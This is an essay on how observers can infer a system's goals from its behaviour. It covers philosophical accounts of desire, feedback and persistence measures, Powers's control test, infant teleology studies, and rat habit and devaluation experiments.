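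An agent can search for something that doesn't exist anywhere, as an explorer does when she looks for the fountain of youth. Her goal can't be explained as a relation to existing things of that kind, as the cat's might be, since there are plenty of mice elsewhere. Nor would such an explanation distinguish her from an alchemist searching for the philosopher's stone. If their goals consisted of relations to actual things, they would have the same goal, since neither search has an actual object. But they would stop at different discoveries, so their goals differ.

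The natural conclusion is that a goal is a state of affairs under some description, and nothing real has to fit that description. Something must then make it true that the cat is waiting for a mouse and not for a bird. People who believe in inner representations can say this is because the cat represents a mouse.

Others explain the cat's goal by its past. Michael and Christensen discuss a proposal by Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly, on which an outcome is the goal of an action if actions of that type brought it about before, and the action occurs partly for that reason. The cat crouches because crouching has helped it catch mice before, so catching a mouse is its goal even if there is no mouse today. The proposal works well for cats but badly for the explorer, because no search has ever found the fountain of youth. A defender could reply that she learned to search by finding other things,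 such as ordinary springs, but none of those successes made anybody younger, so they don't explain why her goal is the fountain of youth.

The most useful reply for an observer appeals to what the system would do if the object were present, because the observer can often supply the object, such as by putting a mouse in the hole or cheese in an empty maze. Nobody can supply a real fountain of youth, but someone could build a convincing fake. If the explorer stops when she finds the fake and resumes her search when she learns it isn't real, she wanted the real fountain and had only believed that she had found it.

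### The same goal with one more condition

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a difficulty that remains even when the object is in plain view. Describe a goal by the conditions that hold when the system achieves it, and then add one more:

$$S = \{p_1, \ldots, p_n\} \qquad S' = \{p_1, \ldots, p_n, p_{n+1}\}$$

How can an observer tell whether the system is directed at *S* or at *S′*? For example, a tennis player might be trying to win the match (*S*) or to win it by a certain margin (*S′*). If she has always won by a wide margin, her record fits both.

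Any particular condition is fairly easy to test. To find out whether a player requires a wide margin of victory, for example, an observer can wait for a match in which the player can still win, but only narrowly. If she keeps trying, she doesn't require a wide margin, though she may still prefer one. If she gives up, she may require one, or she may be exhausted.

A few tests can be enough to choose between a large number of candidate goals. Suppose the observer of the mouse lists 20 conditions that held whenever it went for the cheese, such as its being morning or the lights being on. Any combination of these might be part of the goal, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 candidates. If the mouse behaved reliably, 20 tests, each removing one condition, would be enough to identify the right one.

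The main problem is that the list of possible goals has no end, because every test takes place on some date, in some room and in front of some observer, and the goal could include any of these. No experiment today can rule out that the mouse wants cheese only until next year. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the observer must consider conditions that resemble the original ones or follow from them. If the goal is to obtain cheese, for example, the observer must ask whether cream cheese or legal ownership of some cheese would satisfy it.

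Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that distinguishing *S* from *S′* in general would require precise definitions of the goals, which are impractical outside toy examples. This is part of their case that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Their argument shows that behaviour never fixes every detail of a goal, but not that the observer chooses the broad outline. Every candidate goal that survives the tests must still predict that the mouse will choose cheese over apple under the conditions tested. The candidates differ about untested conditions, and the observer can test the most important of these first. But leaving out details isn't always safe because, as Rajcic and Søgaard point out, a mouse might want cheese with olives but not cheese on its own.

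### A target or a score

*On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) proposes that the goals of intelligent agents are more like targets than utility functions. A target is a state of the world, such as the mouse having eaten the cheese. A utility function also assigns a number to every way of missing the target, such as getting half the cheese or getting it a day late. A goal-model is the same type of thing as an agent's model of the world, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo describes the idea as inchoate, partly because it is unclear what a world-model is.

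Ngo contrasts utility functions, which are "global but shallow", with goal-models, which are "local but deep". A typical utility function can evaluate almost any possible world, but only by simple features such as how much people consume. An architect's vision of a great cathedral includes how all the parts fit together, but it may give no meaningful score to a cathedral that falls short. Similarly, a rocket fixed on a target keeps checking and correcting its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

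An observer can look for this difference in choices between imperfect outcomes. Suppose the mouse can have half a piece of cheese for certain, or an even chance of a whole piece. If its utilities are 0 for no cheese, 0.7 for half a piece and 1 for the whole, it should take the half, since the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5. The observer can't predict the choice from the target "eat the whole piece" without adding a rule for what the mouse does when success is uncertain. The observer could give 1 to the whole piece and 0 to everything else, and would then predict that the mouse will gamble. But that turns the target into a score, and it assumes that half a piece is worth nothing to the mouse. If the mouse makes steady and predictable choices among partial outcomes, a score captures something that the target leaves out.

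Ngo accepts that "steering towards a target" describes an agent less naturally when it is far from its goal. For example, a student who wants to run a major company first has to compare plans by how likely they are to succeed. Ngo suggests that comparing plans may also be steering, at a higher level, because people choose plans that fit their picture of who they are. A commenter on the essay adds that one can sometimes derive a ranking of outcomes from a goal-model, though the ranking may be rough or cover only some outcomes.

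A score can also fit behaviour that need not count as goal-directed. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a robot that constantly twitches. If outcomes are entire histories of the universe, a utility function can give its highest value to exactly the history in which the robot twitches as it does. An observer could do much the same with a target, by declaring that twitching is the robot's goal. Schachner and Carey's participants explained Tim's movements in a similar way, but only when the movements looked intentional. A score over histories can be assigned whether or not they do.

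## What the system does when the goal is blocked

An observer who suspects that a movement is aimed at some outcome can test this by blocking it. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared Romeo with iron filings. If nothing is in the way, Romeo moves toward Juliet in as straight a line as the filings move toward a magnet. If somebody holds a card in front of the magnet, the filings stay pressed against the card, but Romeo soon finds a way over or around a wall. "With the lover it is the end which is fixed," James wrote, and the path can vary indefinitely.

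Several twentieth-century accounts of goals develop this contrast. Their proponents wanted to describe the difference between Romeo and the filings without mentioning desires or intentions, so that one account could cover a falcon, a kidney and a homing missile.

### Feedback, plasticity and persistence

In 1943 Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback. A system with negative feedback uses signals about how far it is from its goal to reduce the distance. A heat-seeking missile steers towards the heat from its target, so if the target moves, the missile turns to follow it. A bullet has no such feedback, so its course doesn't change when the target moves.

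Feedback does not guarantee success. A machine that corrects itself too strongly can overshoot its target repeatedly and never settle. Tugby uses this case to raise a problem for defining a system's goal as the outcome it reliably reaches, since this machine never reaches one. The designer's intentions don't determine the goal either. Rosenblueth and Wiener later pointed out that a weapon could be directed at innocent victims even though its designer never intended that.

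The philosopher Richard Braithwaite focused on *plasticity* in 1953. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different means. Nagel added *persistence*, the tendency to correct for disturbances and so stay on course for the outcome. A falcon has both, because it heads for its prey from anywhere in a field and changes its flight when the prey moves.

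A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after being pushed away, so this behaviour alone doesn't show that a system has a goal. The table compares the marble with a pendulum and with a thermostat that can heat the room but not cool it.

| | Marble in a bowl | Pendulum | Thermostat with a heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the same state from different starting points | Yes | Yes | Only if the room starts out too cold |
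| Returns to that state after a disturbance | Yes | Yes, after swinging past it | Only if the disturbance cools the room |
| Has more than one means of getting there | No | No | No |
| Corrects itself by a signal | Only if the pull of gravity counts as one | Only if the pull of gravity counts as one | Yes |

The marble and the pendulum do better than the thermostat when judged by plasticity and persistence alone, which is the reverse of what Nagel wanted. Unlike all three, Romeo has several means to his goal, since he can climb the wall, dig under it or bribe a servant to open the gate. But requiring more than one means would exclude the thermostat along with the marble, and most people who defined goals in this way wanted to include thermostats.

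### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring that the variable somebody disturbs and the variable that compensates be independent of each other. The laws of nature must allow any value of one to occur together with any value of the other. For a marble at a small distance *x* from the bottom of a bowl, the force that pulls it back along the slope is approximately

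$$F = -\frac{mg}{r}\,x$$

where *m* is the marble's mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *r* is the bowl's radius of curvature. The same formula holds for a pendulum of length *r*. If a 10-gram marble is 1 cm from the bottom of a bowl with a radius of 10 cm, the force is about 0.01 newtons and can't be anything else. The disturbance and the compensation are therefore not independent. In a heated room, the disturbed variable is the temperature and the compensating variable is the heater's output. A room at 17°C may contain a heater that is on or one that is off, so these two are independent.

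In a working heating system, the heater's output and the temperature are not independent, because the thermostat makes one depend on the other. Nagel must therefore mean that the two would be independent if we ignored the wiring that connects them. But we could also ignore the shape of the bowl. On a flat dish, the marble can be 1 cm from the centre with no force pulling it back, and the *r* in the formula describes the bowl rather than a law of nature. Nagel's condition excludes the marble only if we treat the bowl's shape as fixed background and the thermostat's wiring as part of the system, and the condition doesn't justify treating them differently.

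Asking where the energy for the correction comes from may be more promising. The marble rolls back using energy it gained when somebody pushed it up the side, while the heater and a mouse climbing a wall use their own supplies. Requiring a system to have its own supply excludes the marble and the pendulum, but it includes a candle flame, which bends in a draught and then straightens using energy from the wax.

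In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) use flames and hurricanes to argue that returning to a preferred state is not enough to make something an agent. They think the source of the standard for success also matters. A user sets the temperature for a thermostat, but a cell has to regulate itself to keep existing. This distinction is reasonable, but it answers a different question from Nagel's, because an observer can find out which temperature a heating system is keeping without knowing who chose it.

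### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, set aside the search for a definition. They start with systems that people already agree have goals, and measure how persistent and how plastic they are. Their measure of persistence is

$$P = \frac{G/N - R}{1 - R}$$

where *N* is the number of moves the system makes, *G* is the number that take it closer to the goal, and *R* is the probability that a random move would do so. Suppose a mouse makes 40 moves in open space, of which 30 take it closer to the cheese. If half of all random moves would do the same, its persistence is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. If the mouse is at an edge where only a third of the possible moves lead closer, the same record gives about 0.63, because chance explains less of it.

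To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea plot the length of the path a system takes against its starting distance from the goal. They fit a straight line to the points and define plasticity as *Q* = 1/*S*, where *S* is the slope of the line. A system that always goes straight to its goal has a slope of 1, and so a plasticity of 1. If each extra metre of starting distance adds two metres to a system's path, its plasticity is 0.5.

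Lee and McShea measured persistence and plasticity in the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards higher concentrations of certain chemicals. Its persistence was around 0.04 in most parts of the channel, meaning that about 52 in 100 moves went the right way. Its plasticity was 0.714 for one finishing line and 0.502 for another. They also asked a person to find a hidden heat source 40 times by moving one finger over a metal plate. Persistence mostly ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the distance from the source, but plasticity was only 0.176. Lee and McShea warn against comparing the two species because the tasks were so different. They conclude that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, and that being directed at a goal is a matter of degree and may have several components.

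The measures don't test whether a system has a goal, and Lee and McShea don't claim they do. A marble that rolls straight to the bottom of a bowl scores 1 on both, far above the person and the bacterium. The observer also has to know where the goal is before measuring anything.

Neither measure requires anyone to block the system, which is a more serious limitation for the present purpose. Lee and McShea treat persistence as a bias towards the goal from wherever the system is. This can penalise a system for going around an obstacle, the behaviour that James admired in Romeo. Suppose a mouse must walk 10 steps away from the cheese to get around the end of a wall, and then 15 steps towards it. Only 15 of its 25 moves reduce the distance, so with *R* = 0.5 its persistence is 0.2, although it took the best route available. The obvious fix is to measure distance along the shortest open path instead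 of through the wall.

Plasticity has a similar gap because it depends only on the slope. A mouse that wandered for exactly ten metres before going straight to the cheese on every run would have a slope of 1 and a perfect score.

### Powers's test for a controlled variable

William Powers, an American control theorist, developed a procedure in the 1970s for finding out what a system is keeping steady. It works even if the observer starts with no idea of the goal:

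1. Guess a variable that the system may be controlling.
2. Do something that should change that variable.
3. Work out how much the variable would change if nothing opposed the disturbance.
4. Compare this with how much it actually changes.

If the variable changes as much as predicted, the guess was wrong. If it changes much less, something is opposing the disturbance, and the observer has to check that the system's own actions are responsible. Powers also recommended checking that the system can sense the variable, because the system should stop correcting the variable when it can no longer sense it.

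Suppose a mouse in a long corridor settles 60 cm from a toy cat. The observer guesses that the mouse is keeping its distance, and slides the cat 20 cm towards it. If the mouse had only been sitting in a comfortable spot, it would stay there, and the distance would fall to 40 cm. Instead, the mouse backs away, and the distance settles at 58 cm. It has changed by only 2 cm, so the observer keeps the guess.

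The numbers also show how strongly the mouse controls the distance. Suppose it backs away by *K* centimetres for every centimetre by which the distance still falls short. If *d* is the disturbance and *e* is the shortfall that remains, then

$$e = d - Ke \quad \Rightarrow \quad e = \frac{d}{1+K}$$

With *d* = 20 and *e* = 2, *K* is 9. A mouse that ignored the cat would have a *K* of 0.

The test is most useful when two variables normally change together. The mouse may be controlling how large the cat looks rather than its distance from the cat. To find out, the observer replaces the 15 cm tall toy with a 20 cm tall one at the same distance of 60 cm. The mouse should stay where it is if it controls distance, but if it controls how large the cat looks, it should retreat to about 80 cm, where the taller toy looks as large as the shorter one did before.

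Powers's test has trouble with the marble too. A steady breeze would blow a marble across a flat table, but in a bowl it only pushes the marble slightly up the side. If the observer's prediction leaves out the bowl, the marble seems to be controlling its position. If the prediction includes the bowl, the marble moves exactly as far as expected and fails the test. Including the bowl seems right, since it is part of the marble's surroundings. But a prediction that included everything about the mouse's brain and muscles would match the mouse's behaviour, so the mouse would fail too. So the test only makes sense once the observer has decided where the system ends and its surroundings begin.

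*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) makes this decision an explicit part of the experiment. The observer marks off two parts, the system and its environment, each of which can affect the other. The observer then randomly chooses between two interventions on one part and compares how the other part responds. Because the choice is random, a consistent difference in the responses must be due to the intervention, provided nothing else changed with it.

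The size of the difference is a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two interventions lead to the same pattern of responses and 1 bit if the responses never overlap. Consider the mouse from the grid that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Averaged over cheese on the left and cheese on the right, it goes each way half the time, which amounts to 1 bit of uncertainty. Once the observer knows where the cheese is, 0.72 bits remain:

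$$D = H(0.5) - H(0.8) \approx 1 - 0.72 = 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

Here *H(p)* is the uncertainty about a choice between two options when one has probability *p*. If somebody randomly tilts a bowl to the left or the right, the marble always rolls the way the bowl tilts, so it scores a full bit. A strong response to the environment is therefore not evidence of a goal by itself. The framework equates agency with further features of the interaction, such as how persistent and selective it is and how it is organised, rather than with interaction itself.

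Another recent proposal, *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, also relies on interventions. Its tests are meant to separate systems that only appear to have goals from those with a mechanism that stores information about the goal and keeps that information stable. The proposal covers simple physical systems, organisms and AI systems such as large language models. This requirement might finally exclude the marble, but only if "storing information" is defined strictly, because in a loose sense the shape of the bowl stores where the marble will end up.

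### Detours with and without an obstacle

Removing an obstacle can be as informative as adding one. György Gergely and colleagues showed this with 12-month-old infants in 1995. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) summarises that experiment and a later one like it. One group of infants watched a circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object, until they lost interest. A second group saw the circle make the same curved jump with no obstacle in its path. Both groups then watched the circle travel to the object with nothing in the way, sometimes by the old curved path and sometimes straight.

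The infants who had seen the obstacle looked longer at the curved path, although it was the more familiar movement. They seem to have expected the circle to take the shortest way to the object once it could. The other infants looked about equally long at both paths. Nothing they had seen explained the earlier jumps, so jumping might have been part of the circle's goal. Gergely and his colleague Gergely Csibra later described infants as taking a *teleological stance*, in which they explain an act by its outcome and the physical constraints on it, without needing to attribute beliefs or desires.

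A constraint on the body can block an action just as a wall can. In another experiment that Baker and colleagues describe, infants saw an adult switch on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this while her hands were busy holding a blanket around her, and others saw her do it with her hands free. A week later, most of the infants who had seen her hands free used their foreheads too. Only a few of the other infants did, and the rest pressed the box with their hands. Perhaps using her forehead seemed to be part of the adult's goal when she could have used her hands instead.

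Baker and colleagues tested the same kind of inference on 16 adults, using animations of a mouse running to cheese. The adults knew that the mouse usually took a fairly direct path. In one condition it always did. In the other, it passed through the same unmarked spot on every run, even when that was out of its way. After each of four runs, the adults rated whether the mouse would go straight to the cheese from a new starting point or visit the spot first. In the second condition, they at first expected a direct run, but grew more confident with every run that the mouse would visit the spot.

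Baker and colleagues explain this with a model in which agents usually, but not always, choose the cheaper course of action. A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose the direct path costs the mouse 4 units of effort and the path through the spot costs 6, and suppose the probability of each path is proportional to *e* raised to the power of minus its cost. A mouse that only wants the cheese then takes the longer path with probability

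$$\frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-4}+e^{-6}} \approx 0.12$$

A mouse that wants to reach the cheese by way of the spot always takes the detour. If the observer starts out thinking the simple goal is ten times as likely, one unnecessary detour reduces the odds to about 1.2 to 1. A second makes the more complicated goal about seven times as likely as the simple one. If a wall had blocked the direct path, a mouse with either goal would have taken the detour, and the odds would still be ten to one.

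When a mouse goes around a wall and reaches some cheese, the observer should remove the wall and let the mouse run again. If it now goes straight to the cheese, the detour was only a means of getting there. If it still goes the long way, it may like that route, may not have noticed that the wall is gone, or may be acting from habit.

### How much the system will pay

An obstacle can also show how much a system values its goal. In 2017 Shari Liu and colleagues showed ten-month-olds an animated agent that could jump over barriers to reach one of two targets. For one target, the agent jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one. For the other, it jumped a medium barrier but refused a high one. The infants then saw the agent choose between the two targets with no barriers. They looked longer when it chose the target for which it had jumped only the low barrier. Further experiments replaced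 the barriers with ramps of different steepness and gaps of different widths, with similar results.

The infants could not have solved this by counting how often the agent approached each target, because the agent had crossed one barrier and refused to cross another for each target. They had to take the height of the barriers into account.

An observer can estimate how much a mouse values a food by putting walls of different heights in its way. Suppose climbing a 10 cm wall takes the mouse 1 unit of effort, a 20 cm wall takes 3 and a 30 cm wall takes 6. If the mouse will climb the 10 cm wall but not the 20 cm wall to reach seeds, the seeds are worth between 1 and 3 units of effort to it. If it will climb the 20 cm wall but not the 30 cm wall to reach cheese, the cheese is worth between 3 and 6. A simple choice between the two foods would only show which one the mouse prefers.

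The comparison is most reliable when one mouse faces the same walls for both foods, because its climbing ability is the same. If one mouse climbs 30 cm for cheese and another only 10 cm, the first may want cheese more or just be a better climber. Even a single mouse has to be about equally hungry and rested in each trial.

### When the system gives up

Suppose the mouse comes to a wall, scratches at it twice and wanders off. It may not care about the cheese, but it may also be too weak to climb, or not know there is a gap around the corner. Tugby discusses two examples, which the philosopher Lowell Nissen raised against Nagel, of people who have a goal but don't persist. One really wants to unlock a door but gives up at the sight of an intimidating lock, and the other wants to lift a heavy weight but pulls a muscle straight away.

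An agent can look indifferent to its goal throughout a region where it simply can't detect it. Lee and McShea imagine a blindfolded person searching a large field for a pizza he can't smell from more than 10 metres away. Beyond that distance, his persistence may be zero however hungry he is. They suggest measuring persistence separately at different distances, which would show where persistence begins but not whether he wants the pizza when he can't smell it.

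The observer can try to separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. A weak mouse should cross if the wall is lower, and an ignorant one should go around once it has found the gap. If neither change makes a difference, indifference becomes more likely. But lowering the wall can't fully separate weakness from a lack of interest. Suppose the cheese is worth 3 units to a weak mouse, and the effort of climbing outweighs 4 units of cheese. It will refuse the wall. So will a stronger mouse for which the cheese is worth 1 unit and the effort outweighs 2. Both will start climbing once the wall is low enough. To tell them apart, the observer needs a separate measure of how hard climbing is for each mouse, such as how high it will climb to escape a threat.

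Okasha thinks that giving up counts against any attempt to define goals by persistence, because people often pursue something briefly and then change their minds, and their behaviour is still purposeful. This is one of his reasons for preferring an account based on inner representations. Barandiaran and Rama instead allow for giving up in their account of purposeful behaviour, which can end either in success or in what they call coherent abandonment, where giving up makes sense given the system's other goals.

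If a mouse is pursuing cheese, when it gives up should depend on its prospects. It should leave sooner if the wall is higher or there are seeds nearby, and stay longer if it is hungry. A marble stuck behind a ridge stays there whatever else is nearby. A mouse that always gives up after the same number of scratches, no matter what is behind the wall, provides much weaker evidence of a goal, even if it scratches for a long time.

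Persistence can also suggest the wrong goal. Tugby describes an example from the philosopher Douglas Ehring, in which a bird of prey tries to kill but always misses slightly and only wounds its victims. It pursues them from every direction and follows them when they turn, so by the standards of plasticity and persistence its goal is to wound. An observer who suspects bad aim could offer the bird slower prey. If it then kills, its goal was probably not to wound. But this test won't help if the bird's aim is so poor that it misses even motionless prey.

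The obstacle may also give the system a new goal. Scheffler noted that the cat waiting at the mousehole would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it was not crouching there to get cream. A wall can have the same effect on the mouse. If the mouse starts gnawing at the wall, it may be trying to get through to the cheese, or it may have found something it likes to gnaw. The observer can find out which by leaving the wall in place and removing the cheese, as long as the mouse can tell that the cheese is gone.

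## Goals defined as conditional dispositions to act

Some philosophers think that having a goal is just being disposed to act in certain ways under certain conditions. A mouse that goes around a wall when somebody blocks its direct path to cheese was already disposed to do so before the path was blocked. On this view, the mouse wants cheese in much the way that a glass is fragile, and an observer who changes the conditions and watches what the mouse does is testing for the goal itself. Most of these philosophers wrote about desires rather than goals, and the difference matters in some of the harder cases.

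### Three definitions

In 1963 the philosophers Richard Brandt and Jaegwon Kim proposed an analysis of wanting, which Brandt later revised slightly. Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, quotes the later version. A person wants O if the thought that some act would tend to bring O about would increase the person's tendency to perform that act:

$$T(A \mid \text{thinks } A \text{ leads to } O) > T(A \mid \text{does not think so})$$

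Here *T(A)* is the strength of the tendency to perform act *A*. On this definition, a mouse wants cheese if it becomes more inclined to press a lever when it realises that pressing releases cheese. This inclination doesn't have to be its strongest. If the mouse's urge to press rises from 1 to 4 but its urge to hide from a cat is 9, it will hide, but it still wants the cheese. As Piper points out, the definition also implies that somebody who can think about cooking a soufflé to get one, without becoming more inclined to cook, doesn't want a soufflé.

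According to Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definition, an agent desires that P if it is disposed to act in ways that would, if its beliefs were true, tend to make P true. A mouse that wrongly believes the cheese is on the left will run left and find nothing, but it still counts as desiring the cheese because it would have found it if the belief had been true. *Defending the motivational theory of desire* (Pineda-Oliva, 2021) modifies the definition so that only the agent's beliefs about how to get the object need to be true, and perceptions or memories can play the same role as beliefs. This makes the definition easier to apply to a mouse.

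In Jonathan Bennett's 1976 account, which also covers simple systems, a system has G as a goal if it does whatever it registers as a way to achieve G. Registering is similar to believing but more basic. Taken literally, this condition is too strong. A mouse that registers both a lever and a tunnel as ways to get cheese can't use both at once, and if it also registers a cat, it may use neither. "Whatever" therefore has to mean something like "one of these things, unless something else matters more".

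The definitions can give different results. Suppose a mouse has a nervous twitch that always rattles its cage door, and the mouse has noticed this. It is disposed to do something that would rattle the door if its beliefs were true, so on Stalnaker's definition, read literally, it wants the door to rattle. But it wouldn't stamp or shake the bars if it learned that these would also rattle the door. Brandt and Kim's definition and Bennett's therefore correctly imply that it doesn't have this goal.

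### Wanting without acting

A mouse can want cheese yet do nothing about it, because it is asleep or never comes across any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Janet, who craves a mango but has none in the house and isn't willing to go shopping. The standard reply to such cases is that a disposition leads to action only when it is triggered under normal conditions. Janet still has the disposition, because she would get a mango if it were more convenient.

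A mouse that wants cheese may stay away from it because it fears a nearby cat. The conditional definition can still attribute the goal to the mouse if it would go for the cheese under normal conditions. This works as long as the observer can say what the normal conditions are without mentioning the result. If "normal" just means "whenever the mouse goes for the cheese", no behaviour could count against the attribution. It is better to specify that the mouse is awake and able to walk and that no cat is nearby, because the observer can arrange those conditions and the mouse might still ignore the cheese.

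The philosopher Federico Lauria describes a harder case. His Romeo, unlike James's, is so depressed that he has lost any disposition to act, yet he still wants Juliet to do well. Lauria stipulates that the depression has removed the disposition, not just masked it. Pineda-Oliva doubts that this is conceivable. If Romeo recovers and immediately goes to help Juliet, his behaviour doesn't show whether his desire survived the illness or came back with his health. Showing that it survived would take other evidence, such as what Romeo felt while he was ill.

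### Acting without wanting

A similar human example in the literature is a woman who tends to stutter. She is disposed to bring about stuttering but doesn't want to stutter. The usual fix is to require that the agent be disposed to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring about the outcome. This excludes the stutter for the same reason it excludes the twitch.

Dennis Stampe found a counterexample to the repaired version. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and this thought makes him more likely to serve that way. He satisfies Brandt and Kim's condition for wanting to double fault, even though he wants to avoid it.

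Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid this by defining a desire as a state whose function is to produce actions that satisfy it. A belief about double faults doesn't have the function of causing them. This handles the tennis player, but a state's function usually depends on its history, so an observer couldn't establish it just by watching more serves. Behaviour can also distinguish him from somebody who wants to lose the point. A player who wanted a double fault could hit two balls into the net, whereas the nervous player is drawn to one particular serve. This test fails only if his nerves draw him towards every way of failing that he thinks of.

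Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, but not to hear music or news or for any other purpose. Quinn concluded that being disposed to do something isn't enough for wanting to do it. Pineda-Oliva replies that people do some things for their own sake, such as watching a bird fly, and that the man seems odd only because he has no further purpose. If he instead wanted noise, and so turned on radios, opened windows to let in traffic noise and sang loudly, we would readily say he had a goal.

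The comparison is convincing about goals, but less so about desires. The man might say that he hates turning on radios. Pineda-Oliva would treat him like an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. Whether or not that is right, the observer can predict that he will turn on a silent radio. His behaviour is directed at having the radio on, even if he sees nothing good in it.

### Wishes that no act could affect

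People also seem to want things they can't do anything about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists wanting pi to be a rational number, wanting never to have been born, and wanting a committee to decide in one's favour regardless of what one does. A definition based on action seems to exclude these desires.

One reply is that the disposition exists but is never triggered. Pineda-Oliva says this about someone who wants the temperature to drop and would try to lower it if she came to believe she could. The reply works for the weather but not for the committee. There, the person wants a decision that doesn't depend on her acts, so if she acted to influence the committee, its decision would no longer be the one she wanted.

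The other reply is that states like wanting pi to be rational are wishes, not desires. Excluding wishes isn't ad hoc if the definition is only meant to cover goals, because a goal is something that behaviour is directed at, and no behaviour is directed at making pi rational.

The dispositional view also has an advantage over its rivals in explaining why desires usually end when people believe they have got what they wanted. Pineda-Oliva compares it with the view that to desire something is for it to appear good. Somebody who wants to talk to her boss about a pay rise stops wanting to once she has done it, though she may still think it was a good thing to do. If her desire was a disposition to bring the conversation about, it is easy to see why it ended.

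### Acting for an outcome or from habit

Pineda-Oliva has had a habit since childhood of pacing up and down when he answers the phone. He is disposed to pace, so under the simplest dispositional definition he desires to pace. He argues that habits are too rigid to be desires, because a particular stimulus always triggers the same movement. His desire to visit Canada, by contrast, could lead to many different acts.

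Psychologists distinguish goal-directed actions from habits more exactly. *Instrumental Actions*, an introduction to the subject, quotes Anthony Dickinson's definition of a goal-directed action as one that depends on a representation of the causal relationship between the act and its outcome, and a representation of the outcome's current value to the animal. A habit is a connection between a situation and an act, which reward strengthens until the situation is enough to trigger the act. The habit therefore depends on past rewards, and the outcome's current value and the act's current effects don't influence it until the animal learns again.

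An experimenter can tell a goal-directed act from a habit by making the outcome worth less (*outcome devaluation*) or by breaking the link between the act and the outcome (*contingency degradation*). The goal-directed act should decline in both cases, but the habit should continue.

The best-known devaluation experiments are in Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). In two experiments, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets and also received another food whether or not they pressed. Adams and Dickinson then gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods by making it ill after it ate that food. When the rats could press the lever again, but no longer got any food for it, those with an aversion to the pellets pressed less than those with an aversion to the other food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain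 the difference. The rats seem to have combined what they had learned about the lever with what they later learned about the pellets.

The absence of food during the test is important, as *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* illustrates. Devaluation did not change how much the rats in that experiment pressed while the lever gave nothing. When pressing produced pellets again, the rats that had received saline rather than a drug pressed less if they had an aversion to the pellets, because the nauseating food was now punishing the habit directly. Their pressing would have looked goal-directed if the experimenters had only run the test with food.

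The same experiment included a check on whether devaluation had worked. Although the rats kept pressing the lever, those with an aversion to the pellets made fewer visits to the food tray (*p* < 0.01). So an animal can press a lever from habit and still take account of the food's value when visiting the tray. The test identifies which acts are goal-directed, and an observer shouldn't conclude from a habitual act that the animal lacks the goal.

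Making food less valuable by feeding a rat before the test can give misleading results. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues replicated the finding that making rats less hungry has no detectable effect on their lever pressing unless they have previously eaten the food when they weren't hungry. Apparently a rat has to learn from experience that pellets are less appealing on a full stomach. A mouse that keeps working for cheese after a large meal may therefore still be acting to get the cheese, but with an outdated idea of how much it will enjoy it.

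Contingency degradation leaves the food alone and changes what pressing achieves. The strength of the link is

$$\Delta P = P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{no press})$$

Suppose a mouse gets cheese in 20% of the minutes in which it presses and never otherwise, so that Δ*P* is 0.2. The experimenter then starts delivering cheese in 20% of the minutes in which it doesn't press. Cheese follows pressing as often as before, but Δ*P* is now 0, and a mouse that presses to get cheese has no reason to continue. Adding the extra cheese tests Brandt and Kim's condition quite directly, because it changes whether pressing seems to lead to cheese.

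However, free cheese also fills the mouse up and keeps it busy eating. The experimenter can control for this by giving a second mouse free seeds at the same rate. That mouse is as full and as busy, but still has to press for cheese. If it presses more than the first mouse, the first mouse probably presses less because it no longer needs to press to get cheese. The pieces should be small, because the first mouse might otherwise get tired of cheese.

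### How long training changes an act

An act that starts as a way to get food can become a habit. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) describes how rats are usually goal-directed after limited training but develop habits when they repeat the same response for much longer. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, a review, explains that animals hold the goal in memory when they perform goal-directed actions, and perform habits more automatically.

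However, an observer can't tell whether an act has become a habit by counting repetitions or by noticing how smooth it looks. In the first experiment of *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats pressing for sucrose formed a habit somewhere between the first and fifth sessions. In an earlier study from the same laboratory, this had taken eight weeks of training and exposure to alcohol. Yet in the second experiment, by one measure, rats were still sensitive to devaluation after 5 and even 17 days. That result may be misleading, because letting rats eat their fill doesn't devalue food very reliably. Delamater, in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, compared rats that had practised a sequence of actions for 20 or 60 days and found them equally goal-directed on an overall measure.

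An act may still have a goal once it becomes a habit. *Instrumental Actions* argues that habits exist to bring about rewarding outcomes repeatedly, so a rat's habitual lever press still happens in order to get food. On this view, a rat may be pressing for pellets that it would now refuse to eat. This plausibly explains why the rat has the habit. But the dispositional definitions are more useful for predicting what the rat will do when pellets become disgusting or the lever stops working, because that depends on whether the present outcome matters to the rat.

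### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues generalise the dispositional idea by defining agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The mouse on the ice meets this condition because it sets off in the other direction when the ice starts carrying it the wrong way. Their method also aims to identify what the agent values for its own sake and what it values only as a means.

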